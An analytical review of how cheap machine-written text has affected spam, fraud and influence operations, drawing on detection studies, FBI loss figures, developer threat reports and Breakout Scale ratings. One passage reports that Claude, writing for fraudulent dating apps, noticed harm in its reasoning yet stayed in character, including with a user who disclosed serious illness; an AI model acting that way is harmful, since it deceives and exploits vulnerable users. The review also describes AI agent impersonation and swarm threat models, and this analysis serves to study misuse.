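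Writing's actual share of an operator's budget is hard to establish. Musser uses a press estimate that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014, half of it set aside as cash, probably to pay its 600 staff. Some of the staff must have done other jobs, so writing probably accounted for less than half the budget. A 70% saving on writing would then have reduced the total by less than 35%. Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

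Figures for the agency's output are also hard to reconcile. Williams and colleagues cite a count of almost 1,000 items a week from a team of 400 at the height of its 2016 campaign against the US election. That is two or three items per person per week, which even the slowest writer in Musser's data would have finished in about half an hour. The two sources probably count different things, but any precise figure for writing's share of the budget is still a guess.

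Some operators had almost no writing costs to cut. DC Weekly, for example, copied its articles before it adopted AI. For others, the expensive part may be adapting a message for a new audience. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that AI made it more efficient to communicate across languages and formats. A campaign that had to hire translators could therefore save on translation as well as writing.

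### Do operators produce more, and does it do more harm?

An operator can use the savings for more text, better text or something else. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly's daily output rose 2.4 times after it adopted AI, compared with the busier of the months before. They could not see the site's finances or rule out other internal changes.

That increase may be better explained by the site having more material to draw on than by cheaper writing, since copying had already cost so little. Previously, the site could use only articles that already had the slant it wanted, and it took most of them from a few partisan outlets. With a model, it could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media and add the slant itself. The range of topics also widened, with the average article's score on a statistical measure of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

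Organisations with no reason to save money may not automate their writing. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, many of them written by officials across the bureaucracy. No single office would keep the savings from automating that work, and a department that gains status from the size of its staff might resist the change. Private firms that sell influence have a much stronger incentive to automate, since whatever they save on writers is profit.

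Extra text has to be seen to do extra harm, and a tenth article making the same claim to the same readers probably changes fewer minds than the first. More text is more likely to do more harm when someone has a duty to read all of it. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Goldstein and colleagues report that volunteers couldn't tell the GPT-2 comments from comments by people.

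In one experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. On some topics legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on others they answered GPT-3's only slightly less often. Messages like these take up officials' time whether or not they persuade anyone, so sending more of them can do harm in itself.

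### Why cheaper text does little for ordinary spam

The first section's formula for the gain from sending messages in bulk applies directly to spam. With q for the response rate, since p now stands for the usable share, it becomes

profit = N × (q × v − c)

where N is the number of messages, v the value of a response and c the cost of each message.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured q from inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in messages Storm was already sending so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and another tried to spread Storm's malicious software by telling people they needed a program to view an electronic postcard.

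| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Responses | 28 attempted purchases | 316 people ran the program |
| Response rate | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 265,000 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues assumed the spammer would keep about half, or $3.93 per million. Hiring somebody to deliver a million messages cost just under $80. A spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million, and delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to break even.

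A free language model would not have closed that gap. If a writer had charged $50 for the pharmacy message, the text would have cost 14 cents per million messages, because everyone received versions of the same template. Storm's software already varied the wording. Having a model write a separate message for each person would have cost $600 per million messages, even at the lowest generation price in Musser's range, $0.0006 per short post.

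When each message needs its own text, cheaper text makes a campaign newly profitable if the expected income per message, q × v, is between the new cost per message and the old one. For example, a seller who writes individually to 10,000 members of hobby forums, makes $50 on each sale and sells to one person in 1,000 would expect 5 cents per message. With human writers at Musser's average of 44 cents per message, the seller would lose $3,900. With a model at 1 cent per message and no review of its output, the seller would make $400. But if accounts and addresses cost another 4 cents per message, the profit would disappear.

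Better text could also raise the response rate, q. The postcard offer drew about 47 times the response rate of the pharmacy offer, so the offer clearly matters, though running a free program is a much smaller commitment than spending $100. But most messages failed before their wording could persuade anyone. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of them, and in tests with Gmail accounts only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox.

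These rates describe one network in the spring of 2008, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying them to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have changed the result a lot. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided the $80 delivery price. In that case, the main expense was probably the labour of two or three good programmers, and a model that wrote software would have saved the owners more than one that wrote advertisements.

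## What has been measured of machine-written spam and fraud

Judging by Storm's figures, spammers had little reason to pay for a language model, because writing was never the expensive part. They adopted models anyway. The best evidence of the extent of that adoption comes from Barracuda, which sells email security and worked with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

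### How much of the email a machine wrote

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) covers hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. It reports that by the end of that period, models were writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails used for business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which someone typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to send money.

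The researchers measured false alarms by running three detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, assuming that people had written them all. All three detectors showed a steady rise in synthetic email after the release. The published shares come from the most precise detector.

The share of emails that a detector flags still differs from the share that machines wrote. If it flags a share o of all emails, catches a share s of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true synthetic share is

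b = (o − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 90% of synthetic emails, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails, the true synthetic shares are about 56% and 15%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they are about 54% and 11%. False alarms therefore matter much more to the BEC estimate than to the spam estimate. The detection and false-alarm rates in this example are invented.

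The researchers consider their figures conservative. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so it has too few synthetic emails if models help spammers get past filters. But the figures could be too high if people have begun to write more like chatbots since 2022, because the false-alarm rate measured on older emails would then be too low. The 51% is a share of messages, so a few spammers who use models heavily could account for much of it. The data are 19 months old, and the current share may be quite different.

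The synthetic emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and some were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda thinks the change came from attackers testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. That would make sense for an operation like Storm, which lost most of its messages before anyone could read them. In the spam formula, using a model this way would raise the response rate, q, and leave the cost, c, about the same. But the study doesn't measure whether the reworded emails did any better.

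Synthetic emails also conveyed about as much urgency as human ones, so the attackers seem to have improved their English without changing their tactics. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, thought the finding was no cause for concern as long as the spam remained text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

### The personal email that few fraudsters send

Fraudsters can use a model to personalize emails as well as to correct their grammar. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which software searched the web for each person's email address and a model used the results to write them a phishing email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. The advantage was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, which suggests that it came from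 the personal details rather than the model's prose.

Real attackers seem to have made little use of personalisation. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 6,000 phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition that collects reports of attacks. It classified 3,937 as spear phishing (aimed at a particular target), but found personalisation in only 8.6% of those. Among test emails that three models wrote from public social media posts, the share was 75% to 92%. Some of the real emails predate the current models, so the 8.6% may be out of date. However, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed most of them to generic messages that took little effort.

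The text of an email may also be a shrinking part of the fraud. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They didn't estimate how many were synthetic, but 73% asked the reader to follow a link, whatever the story. About 5% carried a PDF, which typically told the story in place of the message. In 2025, 46.9% of fake invoices asked for a call or other offline contact, up from 6.7% in a collection from 2015. A detector that reads only the body of an email would miss the contents of the PDF and the phone call.

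### Web pages, reviews and public comments

Outside email, the share of machine-written text is a poorer guide to abuse. Almost nobody wants spam, whoever wrote it, but many people want recipes or product descriptions and don't mind if a model helped write them.

In March 2024 Google introduced a search policy against "scaled content abuse", defined as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy applies however the pages were made, so it covers a content farm that pays people to paraphrase other sites. It doesn't prohibit a plumber from having a model write one honest page about boilers. Requiring two detectors to agree keeps false alarms low enough to count synthetic pages, but the count would include the plumber's page. To find content farms, an investigator also has to look at how many pages a site publishes, where it got them and what they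 are for.

Reviews have the same problem and are usually shorter, which makes detection harder. OpenAI's detector was 76% accurate on GPT-2's Amazon reviews. If it erred equally often on human and synthetic reviews, it would label 24% of the reviews on a website as synthetic when none were. Even a perfect detector of synthetic text couldn't identify the fake reviews, because a review is fake if its supposed author never used the product, whether a person or a model wrote it.

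Fake comments to public bodies were already very common before modern language models. New York's attorney general investigated the 2017 consultation on net neutrality and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted over 7 million of them with simple software. A language model could hardly have increased the volume much, but it could have made the comments differ from one another, as the GPT-2 comments in Idaho did, and so harder for officials to discount as copies. Language models therefore add more risk for agencies that read comments for new arguments than for agencies that count them, which are vulnerable even without AI.

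### More machine-written spam, or more spam?

Models could take over half of the spam that people used to write without increasing the total amount. Separate counts of spam and phishing are needed to tell whether the total has grown, and those counts conflict.

APWG (2026) recorded 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, about 1% more than the 3.76 million in 2024. Quarterly totals fell from 1.13 million in the spring to 853,000 in the last quarter. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which counts attacks from lists of reported web addresses, found that attacks more than doubled, from 1.96 million in the year to April 2025 to 4.25 million in the year to April 2026.

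Timing may explain part of the difference. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) includes the highest monthly total since April 2023, so phishing seems to have picked up this year. But the Cybercrime Information Center collected 87% more reports in its second year than in its first. A count of reports can rise because criminals attack more or because more people report attacks, and the totals alone can't separate the two.

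Neither count is confined to email. In the third quarter of 2025, APWG said that email phishing campaigns were declining as criminals turned to text messages and QR codes. Phishing by text message grew by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Kaspersky, a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic as spam in 2025, but a trend can't be inferred from a single year's share. It is quite possible that machine-written spam rose steeply through 2025 while total spam barely changed.

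### Do victims lose more?

Reported losses have grown. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises more than a million complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, mostly from Americans.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported losses | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Phishing and spoofing: complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing: losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
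| BEC: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Investment fraud: losses | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |

Complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking the sender's identity) fell by 36% in two years, but losses rose more than elevenfold. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. Anyone judging the harm by the number of complaints would have thought it was falling. The dollar figures are probably too low, because phishing can also lead to losses that the FBI files under other crimes.

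It is much harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI. For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of those losses. The count covers cloned voices and faked videos of celebrities as well as text, so if the complainants were right about what they saw, synthetic text accounts for less than $893 million.

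Victims often can't have known that AI was involved. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (BEC) mentioned it (about 0.5%), although Barracuda found that models were writing 14% of BEC emails by April. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most attempts fail and never lead to a complaint. But the reader of a polished email has no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm done by synthetic text.

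beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, that builds on FBI data. It puts the true cost of online crime at about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, including $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI. The AI figure seems to be the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI multiplied by seven, so it adds less to the FBI's data than it appears to.

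A mention of AI in a complaint also doesn't mean that AI caused the loss, because the fraud might have worked without it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends comparing phishing before and after generative AI became popular. A rough comparison of this kind is possible for BEC, where reported losses rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025 while Barracuda's detectors showed a steady increase in machine-written attempts. This is evidence against a large effect, though better defences could have hidden one. The slow growth in losses may not last. According to APWG, the number of BEC attacks seeking a wire transfer rose by 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and the average amount demanded rose by 45% to $61,732.

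### What models do inside a scam

The largest losses come from frauds that take weeks of conversation. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to talk to the targets. Little of this conversation passes through spam filters, because it soon moves to a private messaging app. Developers can see some of it when the scammers use their models.

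OpenAI described two such operations in February 2026, both very likely based in Cambodia. The first, which it named "Date Bait", advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies kept them talking until a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks.

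Much of the scammers' use of ChatGPT was for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analysed the accounts and helped maintain the website. It also wrote daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much the scammers could take in a final payment they called the "kill". The scammers' messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm either figure.

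The second operation, "False Witness", offered to recover money for people who had lost it to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms and impersonated the FBI's complaint center. They used ChatGPT for advertisements and forged credentials, but most often to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. With this help, a scammer who speaks no English could target Americans individually. That makes the scam cheaper to staff, but the scam involves very little bulk text.

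Anthropic's one fraud case, GTG-15001, involved a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps promising human company. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 messages per user. About a quarter of the profiles were real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. Another company's model suggested replies for them to send. Users paid to keep matching and chatting.

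At Musser's average of 44 cents for a short human-written post, 2.36 million messages would have cost just over $1 million, compared with $1,400 to $57,000 at Musser's prices for generated text. The comparison is rough because those prices are for tweets, and a model in a conversation also has to process the earlier messages. It still suggests that the studio could not have run this business at the same scale with paid writers unless each user brought in much more money. Anthropic doesn't say how much the users paid.

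The fraud was also hard for Claude to detect, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app and neither the payments nor the false promise of human company appeared in any conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character and replied.

Only one of the three operations, the dating apps, depended on bulk text, and even that text was conversation. All three also needed something a model doesn't supply. OpenAI thought that targeted advertisements were a key reason "Date Bait" attracted victims, and that the way a scam reaches people strongly affects whether it succeeds, however much AI it uses.

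### The 2019 forecast and the attention to politics

OpenAI's 2019 list of malicious uses included automating the production of spam and phishing. The forecast was right about how spam would be produced, although the rise in machine-written spam that Barracuda measured began after ChatGPT appeared, more than three years after the release of the full GPT-2. The forecast has been less accurate for targeted fraud, where people still wrote most emails in April 2025. Nobody has shown that automation increased the total amount of spam, and losses have grown most in frauds that depend on winning a victim's trust.

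Weidinger and colleagues came closer in 2021, when they expected scammers to gain mainly from more personal messages and from programs that keep a conversation going. The dating apps used such programs at scale. The experiment with 7,700 people suggests that more personal messages would also benefit scammers, but generic messages still dominate.

Developers' threat reports cover these commercial uses less than political ones. Of the seven operations in OpenAI's February report, four were covert influence campaigns and two were scams. Anthropic described nine influence operations and one fraud. But the dating apps sent more than 2 million messages in two weeks, while the French agency LKM published fewer than 9,000 articles. Press coverage is less lopsided. In the news reports that Marchal and colleagues collected, cases of profit-seeking and fraud together outnumbered attempts to manipulate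 opinion.

Spam and fraud are the first place to look to learn what people mostly do with cheap synthetic text. But counting messages is a crude way to set priorities, because an article can reach more people than a private chat, and harm to an election or a dissident can't be measured in dollars. The case for giving political uses more attention must rest on the harm they do, which depends on whether anyone sees them.

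## Whether influence operations reach anyone

The reach of an influence operation is the number of real people who come across its content. Output is how much the operation publishes, and effect is how much it changes what those people think, discuss or do. Developers can often get an exact count of output because their own models generated it. Reach is harder to measure, and effect is the hardest of the three.

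Suppose the agency in the invented water dispute posts its 300 complaints and the platform records 12,000 views, which is the figure the agency will probably give its client. The agency's own software generated 9,000 of those views. The other 3,000 came from 400 residents, many of whom saw several of the posts. The output is 300 posts, the reach is 400 people, and the effect is the number of residents who turn against the council because of what they read, say 20.

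Persuasion experiments don't measure reach, because researchers give the text to participants directly. In the survey by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points. At that rate, an article would persuade about 95 of 500 readers, but none if only the operator's fake accounts opened it.

An operation can also have an effect without persuading anybody. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. A Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread false stories about Ukraine's president on social media. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who also worked on the study of DC Weekly, followed those stories into Google searches. Searches are better evidence of reach than a count of posts because somebody who searches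 for a story has at least noticed it, though some searchers may have been checking a claim they doubted.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators seldom have audience figures, so most published ratings use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It ranks an operation by how far its content travels. A "breakout" happens when content planted in one community spreads to another.

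| Category | How far the content travels | In the invented water dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The complaints circulate in a single Facebook group |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout on any of them | The agency posts on Facebook and X, but only its own accounts share the posts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts into real communities | Parents' groups on both platforms pass the complaints on |
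| Four | Beyond social media, into the press or broadcasting | Local radio reports that residents are angry |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person takes it up | A member of parliament demands an inquiry |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The council cancels the water contract |

The categories are ranks, so Category Four doesn't mean twice the reach of Category Two. They also don't measure audience size, so a video that a million people watch on one platform can rank below an article in a newspaper with 800 readers. The rating depends on the furthest point any of the content reached. If one post out of a thousand gets onto local radio, the operation is in Category Four even if nobody read the other 999.

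### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report.

| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and graphics for daily broadcasts | Four |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and messages in six languages | Three |
| Bangladesh, for the Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
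| United Arab Emirates, against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, UN testimony and about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| LKM, the French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | A fake news site, invented dossiers and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| People's Mojahedin, the Iranian exiles | Social media posts, synthetic presenters and chats in a real activist's name | Two |
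| Kenya, for the government | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | No rating |

Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. Despite its thousands of articles, LKM got no further than its own network.

Content spread furthest where a broadcaster already had an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the Central African station in 2017, long before the operators had a language model. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Claude's work for Russian state media appeared on the Sputnik and RIA Novosti news services, and at least once on air. One Telegram post that Anthropic traced had about 2,000 views.

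However, a broadcaster's audience is a poor measure of what the model added. Russian state television has a fixed amount of airtime and would have filled it with something else if Claude had refused. Claude may have saved an editor several hours of work without adding any viewers. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through its model.

The ratings are also less consistent than the table suggests. OpenAI reserves Category Three for operations with some sign of a breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. That looks more like Category Two under OpenAI's wording. The treatment of broadcasters is uneven too. The Iranian exiles had their own television and shortwave radio but stayed in Category Two because Anthropic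 considered these part of the operation. The Central African station could have counted as part of the operation too, since Wagner had created it, though local news outlets also carried some of its content.

Some operations may have had few readers because Anthropic stopped them early. The company gives this explanation for LKM, among others. But most of LKM's fake accounts date from June and July 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December onwards. LKM therefore had at least four months to find an audience.

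An operation can rank low on the Breakout Scale and still do serious harm. In the operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an AI agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then held live conversations with his contacts in his name. The impersonation accounts sent a false news headline to more than 30 people, too few to matter on the scale. But the operators were also compiling profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest history, and exposure could endanger those people. Similarly, testimony written for the UN Human Rights Council needs to influence only a few diplomats. Anthropic reports in one place that the testimony was delivered in a live session, and in another that the company could not confirm it had reached its intended audience.

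### "Dark Clark" and the forged email

In October 2026 OpenAI gave an operation a Category Five rating for the first time. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that hid behind invented people and institutions. The company named the Russian one "Dark Clark", apparently after "Mia Clark", the invented person the operators seem to have used to control their fake research centre in Latin America.

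Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays the operators' account of a hoax in Peru. They said that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to the education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

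According to Huo, a Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. That public reaction from a politician raised the operation to Category Five.

The hoax needed very little text, and it isn't clear that a model wrote any of it. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for fake material. Readers in Poland saw a journalist's account of a real event. The widest-reaching operation OpenAI has exposed may therefore have reached those readers without any synthetic text.

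The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their bosses, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press reports confirm the school event and the politician's reaction. They don't prove that the email caused the event, although it is hard to think of another reason for a school in Lima to hold an event about Bandera. The best-documented reaction came from a Pole, and a Category Five rating doesn't show that the campaign achieved its apparent aim of turning Latin Americans against Ukraine.

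### "Bogus Bylines" and the editors

The people behind the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They offered the articles to small and medium-sized websites in emails drafted by ChatGPT, and placed almost 100. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that 12 outlets published them, an average of about eight articles each.

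A small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the invented authors, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warning Americans about the consequences of the war (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that Huo cites.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The comparison is useful because the people and the technology were the same, but the route to readers wasn't the only difference, since the articles, unlike the short comments, also had room for an argument.

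The Category Four rating needs some qualification. "Hoskins" also appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where anyone can post without prior review by staff. Posting there is more like opening a social media account than convincing an editor. The number of published articles also doesn't measure how many people read them.

Michigan Public (2024) quotes Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI helped operators produce and translate more text but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. In the "Bogus Bylines" case, though, good writing was part of the solution, because an operator who can convince one editor can reach all of that editor's readers. Linvill told Huo that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something an Iranian operation would have struggled with a few years earlier.

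### Do supply and demand set the limit?

Publishing more did not mean reaching more people in these cases. LKM published nearly 9,000 articles and stayed in Category Two, while "Bogus Bylines" reached Category Four with about 100. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees a similar pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

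Part of that pattern comes from how the Breakout Scale is defined. An operation reaches Category Four by getting into the media, so it ranks above one that stays on social media, whatever the size of their audiences. Operations that get into the media plausibly do reach more people, since newspapers already have readers, unlike new fake accounts. Measuring the difference would require audience figures.

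In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued against fearing a larger volume of misinformation, because there was already more than people wanted to consume. Most people see little of it, and the small minority who seek it out can find plenty. Additional false stories would therefore mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers. They argued that better writing and personalised messages would not change much either, because producers could already make their material look respectable if they wanted to, and a personalised message still has to reach its target.

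This argument combines two limits that are worth separating. Suppose that an operation publishes n items, that each could attract a readers, and that its audience has time for D readings in total. Then

readings = the smaller of n × a and D

Demand sets the upper limit, D, and once an operation has reached it, more text adds nothing. Distribution determines a. LKM seems to have been far below that limit; its problem was that a was close to zero. An operator in that position gains much more from one agreement with a radio station than from doubling the number of articles.

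Volume is more valuable to an operator who needs only one success. If each item has an independent chance b of breaking out, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If each article had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out (an invented figure), independently of the others, 100 articles would have a 1% chance of producing a breakout, and 9,000 would have a 59% chance. Assuming independence overstates the operator's chances, though. If the same ignored accounts post everything, the articles tend to fail together, and 9,000 variations on a theme may amount to only a few real attempts.

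### Where more text could still matter

Simon, Altay and Mercier had little evidence from working operations that used language models. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues later studied one, DC Weekly, which published more after adopting AI without its articles becoming clearly less persuasive. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the study doesn't test the argument about demand.

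Extra articles may be useful even if nobody reads them, because hundreds of ordinary articles can make a website pass for a newspaper or a research institute. A site with only one false story looks suspicious. The Burke Institute, which OpenAI linked to operators in Russia, filled its site mostly with copied material. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The operation's posts typically had few views, although the Telegram channels connected with it generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

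In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt considers the institute's reach modest and the structure behind it more significant. The institute listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts at her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. A journalist who would ignore an anonymous account might quote an institute with such a list. That is a reason to worry about what the institute could have done later, but only a weak reason to worry about language models, since copying other people's papers doesn't require one.

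*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026, considers whether influence operations could use AI to reach people directly instead of relying on someone else's audience. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adjust to people's responses. The accounts could join an online community, behave like ordinary members for months, and then make an opinion seem common there. People who weren't looking for misinformation could still encounter it, because it would come from apparent acquaintances in a conversation they had already joined.

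Operators have built some of the components of a swarm. The Iranian exiles' agents shared a platform and kept instructions in memory files, so they could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The Malaysian platform's fake accounts behaved normally for a while before the operation used them. Both operations were in Category Two, so neither is an example of a swarm that worked. But an account that a real community has accepted would be much harder to find than one of LKM's websites, so the lack of known successes is weaker evidence against swarms than against content farms.

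Influence operations may also reach people through chatbots. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on "data voids", topics with little or no mainstream coverage. When a chatbot searches the web for such a topic, it may find only pages created to mislead. About 70% of each model's 128 answers on contested matters repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-controlled or pro-Kremlin sites.

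Publishing misleading pages matters in a data void because few other pages compete with them, and their claims then reach users through the chatbot. The 70% figure applies to questions the testers chose for their lack of coverage, not to chatbots' answers in general. It is unknown how many people ask such questions. The misleading pages also need not be machine-written, since a few written by people could be enough.

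DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The DC Weekly study supports the claim about quantity and quality. Developers' threat reports can't settle whether the campaigns influence opinion, because they don't measure it.

### What each observer misses

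A developer can watch an operator plan a campaign and draft its posts, sometimes before anything appears in public. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe an operation directly once it is live, and it then depends on public sources and information from other companies. Even the earlier evidence can be ambiguous or incomplete. OpenAI places a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a grey zone between innocent and abusive requests. When operators use several companies' tools, as those behind "Stop News" did, each developer sees only part of their activity.

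Social media platforms, by contrast, can see which accounts are connected and how many people view a post, but they rarely know how it was written. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, but nobody can tell from that figure alone whether a model wrote the posts or whether any real users read them.

The two views can complement each other. "Michael Harrison", one of the invented authors in "Bogus Bylines", had already surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Seven months later, OpenAI described how the operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch the articles. In the Burke Institute case, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt notes that Meta also found that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on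 sites that host academic research.

Neither AI developers nor platforms see much of what people write with open models. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects the influence technology of GoLaxy, a Chinese company, with DeepSeek-R1, an open model. If an operator runs such a model privately, a platform may still find the operator's fake accounts, but no outside company has the drafts to compare with the posts.

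These blind spots can make operations look either less or more successful than they are. Investigators may miss an audience in private groups or among people who watch a livestream on a shared phone. Anthropic couldn't identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos, so not finding a wider audience is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Its conclusion that the Kenyan posts reached no real people is a strong claim, because the company can't see what happens to content after publication.

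Other factors inflate estimates of reach. Developers publish cases they consider notable, and an operation that gets into the news is easier to notice than one that nobody reads. Operators' own figures, such as those on the Malaysian platform's dashboards, also raise these estimates.

Attention to the threat may help create it. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, said on a Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations has produced a feedback loop, which helps explain why so many contractors have entered the business. If he is right, a report that dwells on how ambitious an operation was may help a contractor sell the next one, even if hardly anyone saw the first. That is a reason to report an operation's failure as prominently as its scale.

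To measure reach better, developers and platforms would have to combine what they know. A developer could give a platform the exact text an operator generated, and the platform could count the real accounts that saw it. Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies do, and *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes a UN-backed observatory for AI influence. Either could make reach easier to measure for text from commercial services, but for text from open models, investigators would still have to start from the posts.

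## How the assessments shaped decisions to release models

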